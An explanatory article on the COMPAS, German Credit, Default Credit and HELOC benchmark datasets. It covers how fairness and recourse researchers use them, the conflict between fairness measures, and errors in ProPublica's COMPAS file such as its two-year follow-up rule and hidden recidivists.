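# COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit and HELOC: Benchmark Datasets for Fairness and Recourse Research and Their Limitations

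## What the four datasets are and what they are used to test

COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit and HELOC are public datasets in which each row describes one person and records what happened later, such as a new arrest or a missed payment. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Florida, and the other three cover borrowers in Germany, Taiwan and the United States, respectively. Computer scientists use all four as benchmark datasets, testing many methods on the same data so that readers can compare the results.

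These datasets matter most to fairness and recourse research. Fairness researchers study whether a predictive model treats groups of people differently, and how to change a model that does. Recourse researchers study what a person turned down by a model could do to get a different decision.

Suppose deputies book a defendant named Ray into the Broward County jail in 2013. He answers a questionnaire, and a commercial program called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) uses his answers to give him a risk score of 6 on a scale of 1 to 10, which counts as "Medium". The county uses such scores when deciding whom to release before trial. A fairness researcher wants to know whether the program makes more mistakes about defendants of Ray's race than about others. Now suppose a homeowner named Carol applies for a home equity line of credit, a loan with her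 house as collateral. The lender refuses her because a model predicts from her credit report that she will fall badly behind on payments. A recourse researcher instead wants to know what Carol should change to be approved.

### Basic terms

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's account of how it built the file, defines Ray's label as a new arrest within two years. The label for a borrower like Carol is whether she was 90 days late or worse at least once in the 24 months after her account opened, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

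But the lender refused Carol, so she has no account and nobody will learn whether she would have paid. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they exist only for people who received a certain decision, such as release or a loan. German Credit has this problem because, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, it contains only applicants to whom the bank granted a loan.

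The base rate is the share of people in a group or dataset who have the predicted outcome. In ProPublica's file, 3,251 of 7,214 defendants were arrested again within two years, a base rate of 45%. Class imbalance is a large difference between the number of people with the outcome and the number without it. According to OpenML, an online dataset repository, Default Credit has 6,636 people who defaulted and 23,364 who did not. A model that predicts that nobody will default is right 78% of the time on that dataset, but it is useless because it identifies none of the people who defaulted.

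A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, by which researchers group people to compare how a model treats them. A train/test split divides the dataset into rows for fitting the model and rows for evaluating it, often 80% and 20%. Researchers evaluate the model on separate rows because it can memorise the ones used to fit it.

Algorithmic recourse is a change a person could make that would turn a model's unfavourable decision into a favourable one. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be approved if she paid down her credit cards. A model might also approve her if she had opened her first account ten years earlier, but she can't change that. Researchers therefore write actionability constraints, which specify which features a person can change, in which direction and by how much. For HELOC, *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019)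 lets the number of recent credit inquiries go down and holds the age of the oldest account fixed.

These rules do not come with the data, and researchers disagree about them. The 2019 paper allows the number of accounts that were ever 90 days late to change, while *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) treats the corresponding yes-or-no feature as fixed.

### Fairness measures

When a model flags some people as likely to be arrested again or to miss a payment, researchers compare several rates across groups.

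- The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. Papers call equal selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom it wrongly flags. Equality on both goes by the name of equalized odds or error rate balance. Equality on the TPR alone is equal opportunity.
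- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. Equality here is predictive parity.

If Ray's score of 6 counts as a flag and he does not reoffend within two years, he is a false positive. How common such errors are depends on whether the researcher measures them as a share of all defendants who did not reoffend (the false positive rate, or FPR) or of all defendants who were flagged (one minus the positive predictive value, or PPV).

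Equal selection rates do not depend on the label. Chouldechova (2017) thinks they can suit hiring or university admissions but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime, and she leaves them out of her analysis in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen rate. Papers combine these gaps in different ways, so the same gaps can produce different scores. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the absolute gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), while *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) averages the signed gaps. If one group's TPR is ten percentage points higher and its FPR ten percentage points lower, the sum is 0.2 and the average is zero.

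"Positive" can also refer to different outcomes in different datasets. Le Quy and colleagues treat the good payer as the positive case in German Credit but the defaulter as positive in Default Credit. With these labels, the TPR for German Credit is the share of good payers whom the model correctly identifies, which equals one minus the FPR under the convention above.

### Why the measures conflict

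Let p be the base rate of a group. Out of everyone in the group, the model correctly flags a share TPR·p and wrongly flags a share FPR·(1−p). The PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags:

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p))

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones instead gives

PPV / (1−PPV) = (TPR / FPR) · p / (1−p)

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so their PPVs differ too. A perfect predictor escapes, as does any model that catches some people with the outcome and never wrongly flags anyone. (So does a model whose flags are always wrong, which helps nobody.)

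Chouldechova applied a rearranged version of this formula to COMPAS, where the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates, a model with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups would have a PPV of 71% for black defendants and 60% for white defendants. If the PPV and TPR were instead both 60% in each group, the FPR would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, close to the 45% and 23% that ProPublica measured. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended it by arguing that its PPV was about equal across races.

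Unequal false positive rates can still do harm. Chouldechova considered a policy under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between the races by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If that difference is twelve months, ProPublica's rates imply that black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. The algebra shows that not every kind of equality can hold at once. Which kind to give up is a moral question, and the answer may differ between jailing and lending decisions.

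Base rates also differ between groups in the lending datasets. Le Quy and colleagues found that 42% of borrowers aged 25 or under in German Credit were labeled bad credit risks, compared with 27% of older borrowers.

Researchers have since put a size on the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, considered scores that are right on average, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. For such scores they proved that

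error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share among people with the outcome − its share among people without it)

Error imbalance is the difference between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between groups in how often the outcome occurs at the same score. Both are weighted sums, with more weight where the groups overlap. In ProPublica's counts of black and white defendants, black defendants are 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without, a difference of about 0.12 before rounding. Only a more accurate score can reduce the total of error imbalance and miscalibration.

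When Elzayn and Goldin ran existing fairness methods on COMPAS, the methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness rose because accuracy fell. A paper that reports a single fairness gap on COMPAS can therefore appear to show progress while a gap it doesn't report gets worse. One weakness of using the identity to score methods is that its terms are signed, so unfairness against one group can cancel unfairness against the other.

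### The four files side by side

All four datasets were created for purposes other than testing fair classifiers. ProPublica built the COMPAS file to audit one commercial product. German Credit came out of a study of computer-assisted credit decisions at a bank in southern Germany. Hans Hofmann donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which lists it as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). I-Cheng Yeh's file on Taiwanese credit card holders, the repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), served to compare six methods of estimating the probability of default.

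Of the four datasets, HELOC has the original purpose closest to its present use. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released it in December 2017 for a contest in explainable machine learning, with Google and several universities as partners. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, the file holds real, anonymised applications for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. FICO had a commercial motive as well as a scientific one, since it argued that models without explanations cannot meet regulatory requirements (FICO, 2018). Lenders have to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and telling them what to change is a closely related task.

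The HELOC class counts below come from *HELOC Applicant Risk Performance Evaluation by Topological Hierarchical Decomposition* (2018) and the feature types from OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023).

| | COMPAS | German Credit | Default Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States (Broward County, Florida) | Germany | Taiwan | United States |
| Years | Scores from 2013–2014, criminal records to April 2016 | 1973–1975 | April–September 2005 | Release in December 2017 |
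| Rows | 7,214, or 6,172 after the usual filtering | 1,000 | 30,000 | 10,459 |
| Features | 51 columns, label included | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Feature types | 31 categorical, 6 binary, 14 numerical | 13 categorical, 7 numerical | 8 categorical, 1 binary, 14 numerical | 2 categorical, 21 numerical |
| Share with the bad outcome | 45% (new arrest within two years) | 30% (broken credit contract) | 22% (default) | 52% (90 days late or worse) |
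| Protected attributes | Race, sex, age | Age, foreign-worker status; sex only in a code that mixes men and women | Sex, age, education, marital status | None |
| Released by, and why | ProPublica, to test a risk score for racial bias | Hans Hofmann, from a study of credit decisions | I-Cheng Yeh, to compare ways of predicting default | FICO, for a contest in explainable models |

The 30% for German Credit is higher than the real default rate. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the file, describes bad credits as "heavily oversampled". Since the PPV depends on p, a bank cannot use a PPV from this file to estimate how often its own flags would be right.

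HELOC has no protected attribute, so researchers can't use it to compute a fairness gap between races or sexes. They instead use it mainly to study recourse and explanation.

### How often researchers use them

The best count of the datasets used in fairness research comes from Fabris and colleagues, who searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for articles with words such as "fair", "bias", "discrimination", "equal" or "parity" in the title. Two of them read the matches and removed papers that used the words in another sense, which left 558 articles. These articles used more than 200 datasets, of which over 100 were used only once.

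Nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles. Adult, a 1994 census extract for predicting who earns over $50,000, led with 118. COMPAS followed with 81 and German Credit with 35, while Default Credit came ninth with 11. HELOC is not among the nine, partly because a paper with "recourse" or "counterfactual explanations" in its title matches none of the search keywords unless it also mentions fairness. The counts are therefore a poor guide to dataset use in recourse research, though a good one for fairness research.

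Fabris and colleagues think the most widely used datasets became popular because they appeared in early, influential work, such as the first papers on discrimination in data mining and ProPublica's 2016 investigation. Authors keep using them because they want to compare new methods with older ones, which already have results on COMPAS and German Credit, and because reviewers recognise the names. Each new paper gives the next author one more reason to do the same. Using familiar data also shows that the author did not make up a file to suit the algorithm, which is a real advantage, though it has little to do with whether the data suit the question.

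Researchers still use German Credit and COMPAS as benchmarks. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, tested a way of training fairer classifiers on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with ten random 80/20 splits of each. d'Alosio and Moussa compared their method with 26 alternatives on five datasets they call "widely adopted", including those three, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Elzayn and Goldin used the same three and a Portuguese bank's marketing data.

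These papers do not all use the same COMPAS records. d'Alosio and Moussa used data on 6,172 defendants, while Asiaee and Aryan, who compared only black and white defendants, used data on 5,278.

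## COMPAS: how the data were assembled and where the follow-up went wrong

Both counts come from a single public records request. ProPublica asked the Broward County Sheriff's Office for two years of COMPAS scores and received them for all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that uses the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They then matched, filtered and dropped records in several rounds, and a mistake in one round raised the base rate by about nine percentage points. Most researchers who use the data still use the version with this mistake.

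### How ProPublica built the files

The sheriff's data contained scores but no later arrests. To find those, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the website of the Broward County Clerk's Office and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. It added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections. This matching fails when someone mistypes a name or birth date, and a bad match can hide a defendant's new arrest or attribute someone else's arrest to them. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15, a rate of 3.75% with a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points.

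Next ProPublica had to work out which arrest had led to each score. It accepted a case if the arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the COMPAS screening, and it removed people for whom it found no such case. Then it looked for a later offence that led to a jail booking. Traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations and arrests for missing a court date did not count, and neither did new charges for crimes that predated the screening. The two-year window came from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. (An arrest is only a stand-in for a crime, of course.)

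In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later retraced these steps from the published files. The sequence below combines his counts with ProPublica's.

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Broward County scored them in 2013 or 2014 | 18,610 |
| The county scored them before trial | 11,757 |
| ProPublica left out the last 756 ID numbers | 11,001 |
| ProPublica dropped people without usable case records | 10,331 |
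| ProPublica applied its two-year rule | 7,214 |
| ProPublica filtered the file for its regression | 6,172 |

Nobody has explained the 756 ID numbers. The IDs are not in date order, so the people they belong to were not simply the latest arrivals. Barenstein notes that ProPublica's records covered many of these people for a full two years. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 11,001 as the size of the dataset.

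The final step keeps people whose screening and arrest were within 30 days of each other, and drops those with no score category or a charge coded "O". ProPublica needed details of the original case for its regression but not for its error tables, so the regression covers 6,172 people and the tables cover 7,214.

### The columns and the missing questionnaire answers

The file of 7,214 people has 51 distinct columns and two duplicates. The column names appear in the notebook *Bachelors thesis analyses* on the University of Helsinki's code server and in Baselight's copy of a closely related ProPublica file.

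| Subject | Columns |
|---|---|
| Identity | id, name, first, last, dob |
| Demographics | sex, age, age_cat, race |
| Criminal history | juv_fel_count, juv_misd_count, juv_other_count, priors_count |
| COMPAS scores | decile_score, score_text, type_of_assessment, v_decile_score, v_score_text, v_type_of_assessment |
| Screening dates and intervals | compas_screening_date, screening_date, v_screening_date, days_b_screening_arrest, c_days_from_compas |
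| Original charge and jail stay | c_case_number, c_offense_date, c_arrest_date, c_charge_degree, c_charge_desc, c_jail_in, c_jail_out |
| Custody | in_custody, out_custody |
| New arrest | r_case_number, r_charge_degree, r_days_from_arrest, r_offense_date, r_charge_desc, r_jail_in, r_jail_out |
| New violent offence | violent_recid, vr_case_number, vr_charge_degree, vr_offense_date, vr_charge_desc |
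| Follow-up period | start, end, event |
| Labels | is_recid, is_violent_recid, two_year_recid |

A model for predicting new arrests can legitimately use demographics, criminal history and the original charge. The columns about the new arrest reveal the outcome, as does is_recid, which marks a new arrest at any point up to April 2016. is_recid differs from two_year_recid for only 220 of the 7,214 people, so copying it would predict two_year_recid correctly 97% of the time.

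The age column overstates nearly every defendant's age at screening, which is the age a study of recidivism needs. ProPublica instead calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data. Barenstein puts the discrepancy at up to two years, but the dates imply that a defendant screened in January 2013 was over three years younger than the age listed in the file. Someone aged 23 at screening can therefore be placed in the 25-to-45 age group. This error matters because age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's own regression.

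A larger gap is that the file lacks most of the inputs to a COMPAS score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, used Northpointe's documentation to see which inputs they could reconstruct. The score for general recidivism combines current age and age at first arrest with three subscales, each of which summarises several questionnaire items. The researchers could compute all 4 items on criminal involvement after adding probation records from the Clerk's Office. They could compute none of the 12 items on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse, so 22 of the 26 items were missing. For the separate score that predicts violent offences, they could compute 11 of 26 items.

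The missing items include the defendant's usual grades in high school, whether he has a job, how hard he finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage, and whether he was using drugs when he was arrested. Parole violations and fights with other inmates or staff are missing from the violence score.

Papers often put the number of COMPAS inputs at 137, which is the length of the questionnaire. equivant (formerly Northpointe) objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items are "needs factors" that the risk score does not use. The tables of Rudin and colleagues support this objection, since all the subscales behind both scores add up to only 40 items, though that is still far more than the file has.

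So nobody outside the company can recompute Ray's score of 6 or check whether a clerk entered one of his answers wrongly. Rudin and colleagues found many people with low scores and long criminal records. One man had the lowest possible violence score and 28 prior charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon. We can't tell from the public data whether ProPublica matched him to another man's court records, somebody made a mistake on the questionnaire, or the formula gives great weight to something else, such as his age.

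### The dispute over error rates

ProPublica counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more, meaning "Medium" or "High", as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. These are ProPublica's counts for the two largest groups.

| | Black, score 1–4 | Black, score 5–10 | White, score 1–4 | White, score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

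The first row gives the false positive rates:

- black defendants: 805 / (990 + 805) = 805 / 1,795 = 44.85%
- white defendants: 349 / (1,139 + 349) = 349 / 1,488 = 23.45%

The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag, or one minus the true positive rate:

- black defendants: 532 / (532 + 1,369) = 532 / 1,901 = 27.99%
- white defendants: 461 / (461 + 505) = 461 / 966 = 47.72%

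ProPublica based its charge of racial bias largely on these four numbers. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged as higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than black defendants who did to be scored as low risk.

Northpointe divided the same 805 black defendants, who were flagged but had no new arrest, by all 2,174 black defendants COMPAS flagged (805 + 1,369), which gives 37%. Of the 854 white defendants flagged, 41% had no new arrest. The positive predictive values are therefore 63% and 59%, so a flag was, if anything, slightly more reliable for black defendants. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the base rates of rearrest, which were 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

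Neither side got its sums wrong. The false positive rate describes what happens to people who will not reoffend, and nobody can pick those people out on the day of the screening. The PPV describes people with a flag, and a judge looking at Ray's 6 knows that he is one of them. The formula from the previous section connects the two. It gives the odds that a flagged person has a new arrest, PPV / (1−PPV), as (TPR / FPR) · p / (1−p):

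- black defendants: (0.7201 / 0.4485) × (0.5143 / 0.4857) = 1.606 × 1.059 = 1.70, a PPV of 63%
- white defendants: (0.5228 / 0.2345) × (0.3936 / 0.6064) = 2.229 × 0.649 = 1.45, a PPV of 59%

The likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest. This factor is smaller for black defendants, but their odds are higher both before and after the flag is taken into account.

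ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* got this point wrong. It cited the likelihood ratios as proof that it had dealt with the base rates, and concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. ProPublica's own table shows the opposite. Among defendants with higher scores, 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants reoffended.

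Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped "Medium" scores with "High" ones. ProPublica answered that, according to Northpointe's guide, both are of interest to supervision agencies, and that a stricter threshold makes the disparity starker. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as flags, the false positive rate falls to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged. The ratio between the rates is larger at this threshold, but the difference shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

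ProPublica's better answer about base rates was its regression, which tested whether race still predicts the score after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the type of charge and whether the person had a new arrest. Being black multiplied the odds of a "Medium" or "High" score by 1.61. In the regression's reference case, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest has about an 18% chance of such a score, and an otherwise identical black man has about a 26% chance. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison. The relative increase is smaller for people with long records, who probably score high anyway.

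Rudin and colleagues dispute that finding. They plotted raw COMPAS scores against age and found that the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to someone with no criminal history, followed a curve. It fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Northpointe's documentation describes a straight line. A regression that gets the effect of age wrong can attribute some of it to race, because the black defendants in the file are younger on average. ProPublica's regression used three age bands, not the straight line that Rudin and colleagues say it assumed, but bands also fit a curve badly. After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race". With 22 items missing, I doubt anyone could support a stronger conclusion either way.

 

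Other researchers agreed with Northpointe. CJI, a criminal justice institute, reports that Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and its own Kristin Bechtel reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. They tested whether people with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in both groups, which is close to what Northpointe tested. Their result therefore doesn't change the gap in false positive rates.

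### The two-year rule

Everyone in this debate used the same file, and nobody noticed the error in it until Barenstein counted how many people were screened in each week. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so ProPublica could follow people for two years only if they were screened by April 1, 2014. The two-year file nevertheless includes 998 people screened after that date, some as late as the end of December 2014, and all of them had a new arrest.

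ProPublica kept people in the data if its records covered the two years after their screening, or if they were arrested again within those two years. For two men screened on October 1, 2014, for example, the records might cover only 18 months. If police arrest one of them in March 2015, he stays in the file as a recidivist. If the other is not arrested, ProPublica drops him because nobody knows what he will do in the remaining six months. As a result, the only people left from late 2014 are those with new arrests.

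Of the 10,331 people with usable records, 3,473 had a new arrest at some point and 6,858 did not. The two-year file kept all but two of those with a new arrest and only 3,743 of those without one. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica applied this rule deliberately or by accident.

He corrected this by dropping everyone screened after April 1, 2014. Of the 6,216 people left, 2,253 had a new arrest within two years, which lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. He checked the result with a survival analysis, which uses each person's record for as long as it runs and so needs no two-year rule. Among all 10,331 people, the estimated share with a new arrest within two years was 34%. The same method gives 37% for the corrected file and 46% for ProPublica's.

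The formula shows which other measures should move. The false positive rate depends only on people without a new arrest, and all 3,963 of them remain, so it stays at exactly 32.35%. The true positive rate could have changed, but COMPAS had flagged 62% of the 998 extra people and 63% of the other recidivists, so it hardly does. What changes is p:

- ProPublica's file: PPV / (1−PPV) = 1.935 × (0.451 / 0.549) = 1.59, a PPV of 61%
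- corrected file: PPV / (1−PPV) = 1.937 × (0.362 / 0.638) = 1.10, a PPV of 52%

Barenstein's corrected tables confirm this for each race. The negative predictive value in the last row is the share of unflagged people who were not arrested again.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
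| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after its mistake is corrected. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in PPV grows from 3.8 points to 6.0 (with a standard error of just over two points). The correction removes a third of the white recidivists and 29% of the black ones, so the white base rate falls proportionally more. In the corrected data, more than half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest.

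Barenstein lists accuracy among the measures that barely change, and it rises only from 65.4% to 65.8%. But a rule that predicts no new arrest for anybody is right 54.9% of the time on ProPublica's file and 63.8% of the time on the corrected one, so COMPAS's lead over that rule shrinks from about ten points to about two. This does not show how good the score itself is, because Northpointe did not choose the threshold of 5 to maximise accuracy. It does matter a good deal for anyone using the file as a benchmark, because a model with 66% accuracy is modestly better than the rule on the old data but barely better on the corrected data.

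Individual predictions also change. Recidivists become the majority at a score of about 5.3 in ProPublica's file and about 6.9 in the corrected file. Ray's score of 6 lies between the two, so most people with his score reoffend in ProPublica's file but not in the corrected one. A model that learns probabilities from the uncorrected file will tend to overstate everyone's risk. If it is also given the screening date, it can learn to predict that everyone screened in the second half of 2014 reoffends.

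Barenstein thought the practical importance of the error might be limited, since Northpointe presumably did not build COMPAS on data with the same fault. That is a fair point about COMPAS itself, but it is less reassuring about the many papers that train new models on this file. He also found the same fault in the files ProPublica made for violent offences. One of those files also omits people whose new offence was non-violent, although they should be counted among those without a new violent offence.

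### What the correction leaves open

The most obvious remaining problem is time in custody. Someone in prison has little chance to commit a new offence in Broward County, so ProPublica subtracted time in jail or prison when deciding whether it had observed a person for two years. It did this only for people without a new arrest, and Barenstein's cutoff does not correct the difference. Among people without a new arrest, about 90% of those screened before mid-January 2014 have two years of recorded time out of custody, but the share drops to 71% by April. A January cutoff would therefore treat people with and without a new arrest more alike. Barenstein tried January 15 and got a base rate of 36.3% instead of 36.2%, which suggests that the problem is real but small. He also estimated that fewer than 2% of recidivists committed the new offence while still in custody for the old one. Removing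 them would lower the base rate by less than a percentage point.

He found no explanation for a sharp drop in screenings in June and July 2013. The drop also appears in the county's raw scores, so ProPublica did not cause it. The few people screened in those months resemble the rest, except that they waited an average of 3.3 days in jail for the screening, compared with 0.6 days for everyone else. The county may have fallen behind on its paperwork, or some records may never have reached ProPublica, but only Broward County could confirm the cause. The first quarter of 2013 is also unusual. It has more screenings than later quarters and a base rate of 38.4%, compared with about 35% in every other quarter before the cutoff.

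Barenstein's corrected file leaves out the same 756 ID numbers and the same people without case records as ProPublica's, so that the two files would differ in only one respect. He did not examine the wrong matches by name and birth date, or how ProPublica chose a screening date for the 688 people who had several. A defendant who died or moved to another state may stop appearing in Florida's records, in which case he is counted as someone who did not reoffend.

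*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that changing the cutoff can't fix. A two-year follow-up includes arrests made after the original case closed, but a judge deciding on pretrial release is concerned with what the defendant does before then. On this view, even a perfectly assembled two-year label would cover the wrong period for pretrial release decisions, which are Broward County's main use of the score.

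### Whether later papers and software adopted it

Rudin and colleagues may have avoided the cutoff error before anyone had described it. ProPublica published its raw data and analysis code, but not the code that prepared the raw data for analysis. Rudin and colleagues therefore wrote their own, and required two years of follow-up for everyone wherever the analysis involved recidivism. When they repeated ProPublica's regression on 5,759 people from the rebuilt data, the coefficient for black defendants was 0.521, compared with ProPublica's 0.477. The regression may have other faults, but the faulty cutoff did not produce its result. Rudin and colleagues put the rebuilt data online, but few papers seem to have used them.

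The original numbers are easy to find in work published after 2019. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) reports a recidivism rate of 45% among 7,214 people, and *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same 7,214. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), a critique of careless data handling, also uses the two-year file for its comparison, though the cutoff matters less there because the comparison is about how papers recode race. The number of defendants in Asiaee and Aryan's 2026 experiments, 5,278, matches the total of 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants in ProPublica's sample of 6,172. That sample has 2,809 recidivists, a base rate of 45.5%, so the filtering that produced it did not correct the error.

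*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) works around this problem by studying how long each defendant went before a new offence. It starts from about 10,000 defendants and uses short follow-ups without treating them as two years long.

Many researchers load COMPAS from a software library and never see the original file. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit from IBM, long applied ProPublica's filters without limiting the screening date, and its current loader has no option to do so. Responsibly, a Python library, follows "the same preprocessing as the original analysis" and uses is_recid as its label. R Documentation's *Modified COMPAS dataset* describes a version with 6,172 rows. OpenML offers a version built from one of ProPublica's survival files, also with is_recid as the label, so people with quite different lengths of follow-up are labelled as if they were comparable.

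mlr3fairness, a library for the R language, is the odd case. Its documentation cites Bao and colleagues, whose paper lists the unequal follow-up among the faults of COMPAS, and it tells users not to test new fairness methods on the data at all. It then supplies the usual 6,172 rows. The screening date is not among the columns, so a user who has read Barenstein and wants to apply his one-line correction has to go back to ProPublica's original file to do it.

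## COMPAS: what a recorded arrest can stand for

Barenstein's cutoff corrects the follow-up period, but the label still records new arrests, while the county wants to know about new crimes. A judge deciding whether to release Ray cares whether he will steal a car, even if nobody catches him. No dataset can fully record who commits new crimes, because police never hear about some crimes, fail to solve others, and sometimes arrest the wrong person.

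*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calls people who reoffend without a new arrest "hidden recidivists". They matter to fairness research because one racial group may contain more of them than another. The evidence for this is strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

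### An example with equal offending

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in each group reoffend within two years. Police arrest 400 of these 500 in group A but only 250 in group B, and they arrest nobody who did not reoffend. A researcher adjusts a model until its error rates, measured against arrests, are the same in both groups. In each group, the model flags 60% of the people with a new arrest and 30% of those without one.

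| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 250 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 240 | 150 |
| Flagged, without a new arrest | 180 | 225 |
| Measured true positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Measured false positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Hidden recidivists | 100 | 250 |
| Hidden recidivists flagged, if the model flags 60% of them | 60 | 150 |
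| Flagged people who did not reoffend | 120 | 75 |
| Actual true positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Actual false positive rate | 24% | 15% |

The lower half of the table shows the results if chance determines which recidivists police catch, so that those they miss look just like those they catch. The model then wrongly flags 24% of the people in group A who do not reoffend, compared with 15% in group B. The positive predictive value measured against arrests is even more misleading. It is 57% in group A and 40% in group B, which makes a flag seem less reliable in group B, but 80% of the flagged people in group B reoffended, compared with 71% in group A.

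Suppose instead that hidden recidivists look like everyone else without a new arrest, so the model flags only 30% of them. The actual false positive rate is then 30% in both groups, but the actual true positive rate is 54% in group A and 45% in group B. No assumption about the hidden recidivists makes both rates equal across the groups. Each group has 500 people who reoffend and 500 who don't, so equal error rates would require equal numbers of flags, but the model flags 420 people in group A and 375 in group B.

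### How hidden recidivists could change the COMPAS results

COMPAS flagged 59% of the black defendants in ProPublica's file and 35% of the white defendants. Many people take the conflict between fairness measures to mean that the gap in error rates only reflects the gap in base rates, and would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues checked this by assuming equal reoffending rates and attributing the whole difference in arrests to white defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

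For simplicity they assumed that police make no false arrests and that every black defendant who reoffends is arrested. (The method also works without the second assumption.) Let h be the number of hidden recidivists among white defendants and f the number of those whom COMPAS flagged. With ProPublica's counts, the actual rates for white defendants are

false positive rate = (349 − f) / (1,488 − h)

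false negative rate = (461 + h − f) / (966 + h)

Raising the white base rate to the black one takes about 296 hidden recidivists, or 12% of white defendants. Nobody knows how many of the 296 COMPAS flagged, so f could be anything from 0 to 296. That gives these ranges:

| | White defendants, if both groups reoffend equally | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 4% to 29% | 45% |
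| False negative rate | 37% to 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% to 94% | 63% |

Even if both groups reoffend at the same rate, the gap is therefore at least 16 percentage points in false positive rates and at least 9 points in false negative rates. ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS would still apply at this threshold, though the score might have looked much better at identifying white recidivists.

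Fogliato and colleagues also worked out when the true gaps would be smaller than the ones ProPublica measured. The false positive gap would be smaller only if COMPAS flagged less than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the false negative gap would be smaller only if it flagged more than 52%. Both conditions can't hold at once, so at least one gap is wider than ProPublica measured, and both are wider if COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52%.

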